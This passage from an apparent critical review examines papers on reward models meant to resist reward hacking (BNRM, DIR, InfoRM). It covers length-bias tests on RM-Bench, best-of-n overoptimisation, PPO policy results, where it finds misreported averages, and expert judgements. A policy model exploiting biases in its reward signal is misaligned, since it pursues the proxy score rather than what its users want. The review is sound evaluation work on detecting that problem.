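The Bradley-Terry model learned to reward or penalise the sentence, depending on which the training data favoured. InfoRM reduced the effect by roughly two thirds without being given any information about the bias, so a bottleneck can weaken a predictive spurious feature, though this is not guaranteed. DIR did best when the sentence was misleading, but it penalised the sentence even when the training data did not justify a penalty. Duan and colleagues did not run this test on BNRM, although it would directly check their central claim.

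On the dataset with bold text, DIR also reduced the preference for bold from 89.0% to 51.2%. Accuracy rose on three of the four parts of a filtered RewardBench and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the other.

### Length bias on RM-Bench

RM-Bench tests how reward models perform when the link between style and quality breaks. In its Hard comparisons, the wrong response is longer or better formatted than the correct one, while in its Easy comparisons style favours the correct response. A reward model that relies less on style should do better on Hard and may do slightly worse on Easy, so the gap between the two should narrow.

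Duan and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the correlation between reward and response length on the Hard part. It falls from 0.488 for Bradley-Terry to 0.123 for BNRM. The accuracies, shown here with those for DIR, are less encouraging:

| Model | Correlation with length | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, Gemma-2B | 0.488 | 76.4% | 33.6% | 42.8 |
| BNRM, Gemma-2B | 0.123 | 82.9% | 36.3% | 46.6 |
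| Bradley-Terry, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.481 | 89.0% | 39.9% | 49.2 |
| DIR against length, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.424 | 88.7% | 44.3% | 44.4 |
| DIR against length and sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.445 | 88.0% | 46.9% | 41.1 |

BNRM gains 2.7 points on Hard but 6.5 on Easy, so the gap between them widens. When style and correctness conflict, it still picks the wrong response almost two thirds of the time. DIR shows the expected pattern, improving on Hard and losing slightly on Easy, but its accuracy on Hard is still below 50% and its correlation with length hardly changes. The two methods used different backbones and training data, so each is comparable only with its own Bradley-Terry baseline.

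The correlation between length and reward can fall without the bias falling, because it pools responses to different prompts and preference data don't fix the zero point of the reward for each prompt. Suppose two prompts each have a short answer with a reward of 0 and a long one with a reward of 1. The correlation is 1. Now add 10 to both rewards for the second prompt. The correlation drops to 0.10, but the long answer still scores 1 higher than the short one on both prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average reward and length before calculating the correlation would avoid this.

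A positive correlation between reward and length does not necessarily mean that the model learned to prefer longer responses. In the Skywork data that Li and colleagues used, the preferred responses were shorter on average (623 tokens, against 707 for the rejected ones, including the prompt), but a Bradley-Terry model trained on this data still had a correlation of 0.533.

### Best-of-n selection

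Best-of-$n$ sampling tests BNRM on responses selected by its own scores. Duan and colleagues generated up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5. They used proxy reward models trained on 40,000 pairs to select the best response, and a larger reward model based on Mistral-7B as the gold standard. With Gemma-2-2B, as $n$ grew, the Bradley-Terry model's selections had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores. BNRM's selections had the highest gold scores.

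This is good evidence that BNRM's scores hold up under moderate selection better than a standard model's. But the gold model was also trained on Unified-Feedback, so it may share biases with the models it is used to evaluate. The selection was also much milder than in Coste and colleagues' ensemble experiments, which used up to 12,500 responses.

### Policies trained with BNRM

Duan and colleagues used their 8-billion-parameter reward model to train two policies with PPO on 20,000 prompts, then tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. They report that the average score rose from 62.83 to 74.98 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 55.68 to 62.25 for a weaker Llama-3 model that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

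The starting averages are wrong. Averaging the eight listed scores gives 67.51 and 62.08, so the gains are only about 7.5 and 0.2 points. The explanation appears in the DIR paper, which shares an author with BNRM's. Its table has almost exactly the same baseline scores and the same printed averages, but includes a ninth benchmark, ProcessBench, on which the starting policies scored only 25.4 and 4.5. The BNRM table leaves out ProcessBench but keeps the old averages for every baseline. Here are the averages over the eight benchmarks, with DIR added from its own paper:

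| Reward used in PPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B, supervised only |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 67.5 | 62.1 |
| Skywork Bradley-Terry | 67.5 | 62.8 |
| Skywork with length penalty | 65.9 | 62.6 |
| PoE (length-debiased) | 67.5 | 63.9 |
| ALBM (length-debiased) | 68.6 | 63.6 |
| InfoRM | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| DIR | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| BNRM | 75.0 | 62.3 |

For the weaker policy, BNRM now ranks below every alternative except InfoRM and no training. It improved instruction-following by 7.5 points but lost 11.8 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

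For the stronger policy, BNRM still has the highest average, but two benchmarks account for 94% of the gain. TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 32.6 to 72.0, and RACE, a reading test, rose from 66.5 to 83.3. The other six rose by 0.6 points on average. The policy probably already knew the answers and began to give them in a form that the scoring program accepted, since it is unlikely to have learned thousands of facts from a reward model and 20,000 general prompts. Before training, this policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 16 points lower on TriviaQA than the weaker model, which supports this explanation. A more usable answer format is a real improvement, but it is little evidence about reward hacking.

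### Judgements by GPT-4.1 and two experts

Duan and colleagues also compared the stronger policy with its starting point on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the trained policy won 50% of comparisons, tied 28% and lost 22%. Two experts then judged 50 of the pairs without knowing which policy had written which answer:

| Judge | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
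| First expert | 52% | 6% | 42% |
| Second expert | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | 51% | 18% | 31% |

The average lead is 20 percentage points. If the experts' judgements were independent, the 95% interval would be about 3 to 37 points. But both experts judged the same 50 pairs, and if their judgements were perfectly correlated, it would be about −4 to 44. Chance could easily explain the first expert's 26 wins and 21 losses, but not the second's 25 wins and 10 losses.

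The experts compared the policy trained with BNRM against the same policy before PPO training, so even a precise win would show only that training with BNRM improved the answers. To show that BNRM is a better reward, they would need to compare its policy with one trained on the ordinary Skywork reward, using the same prompts and the same KL divergence from the starting policy.
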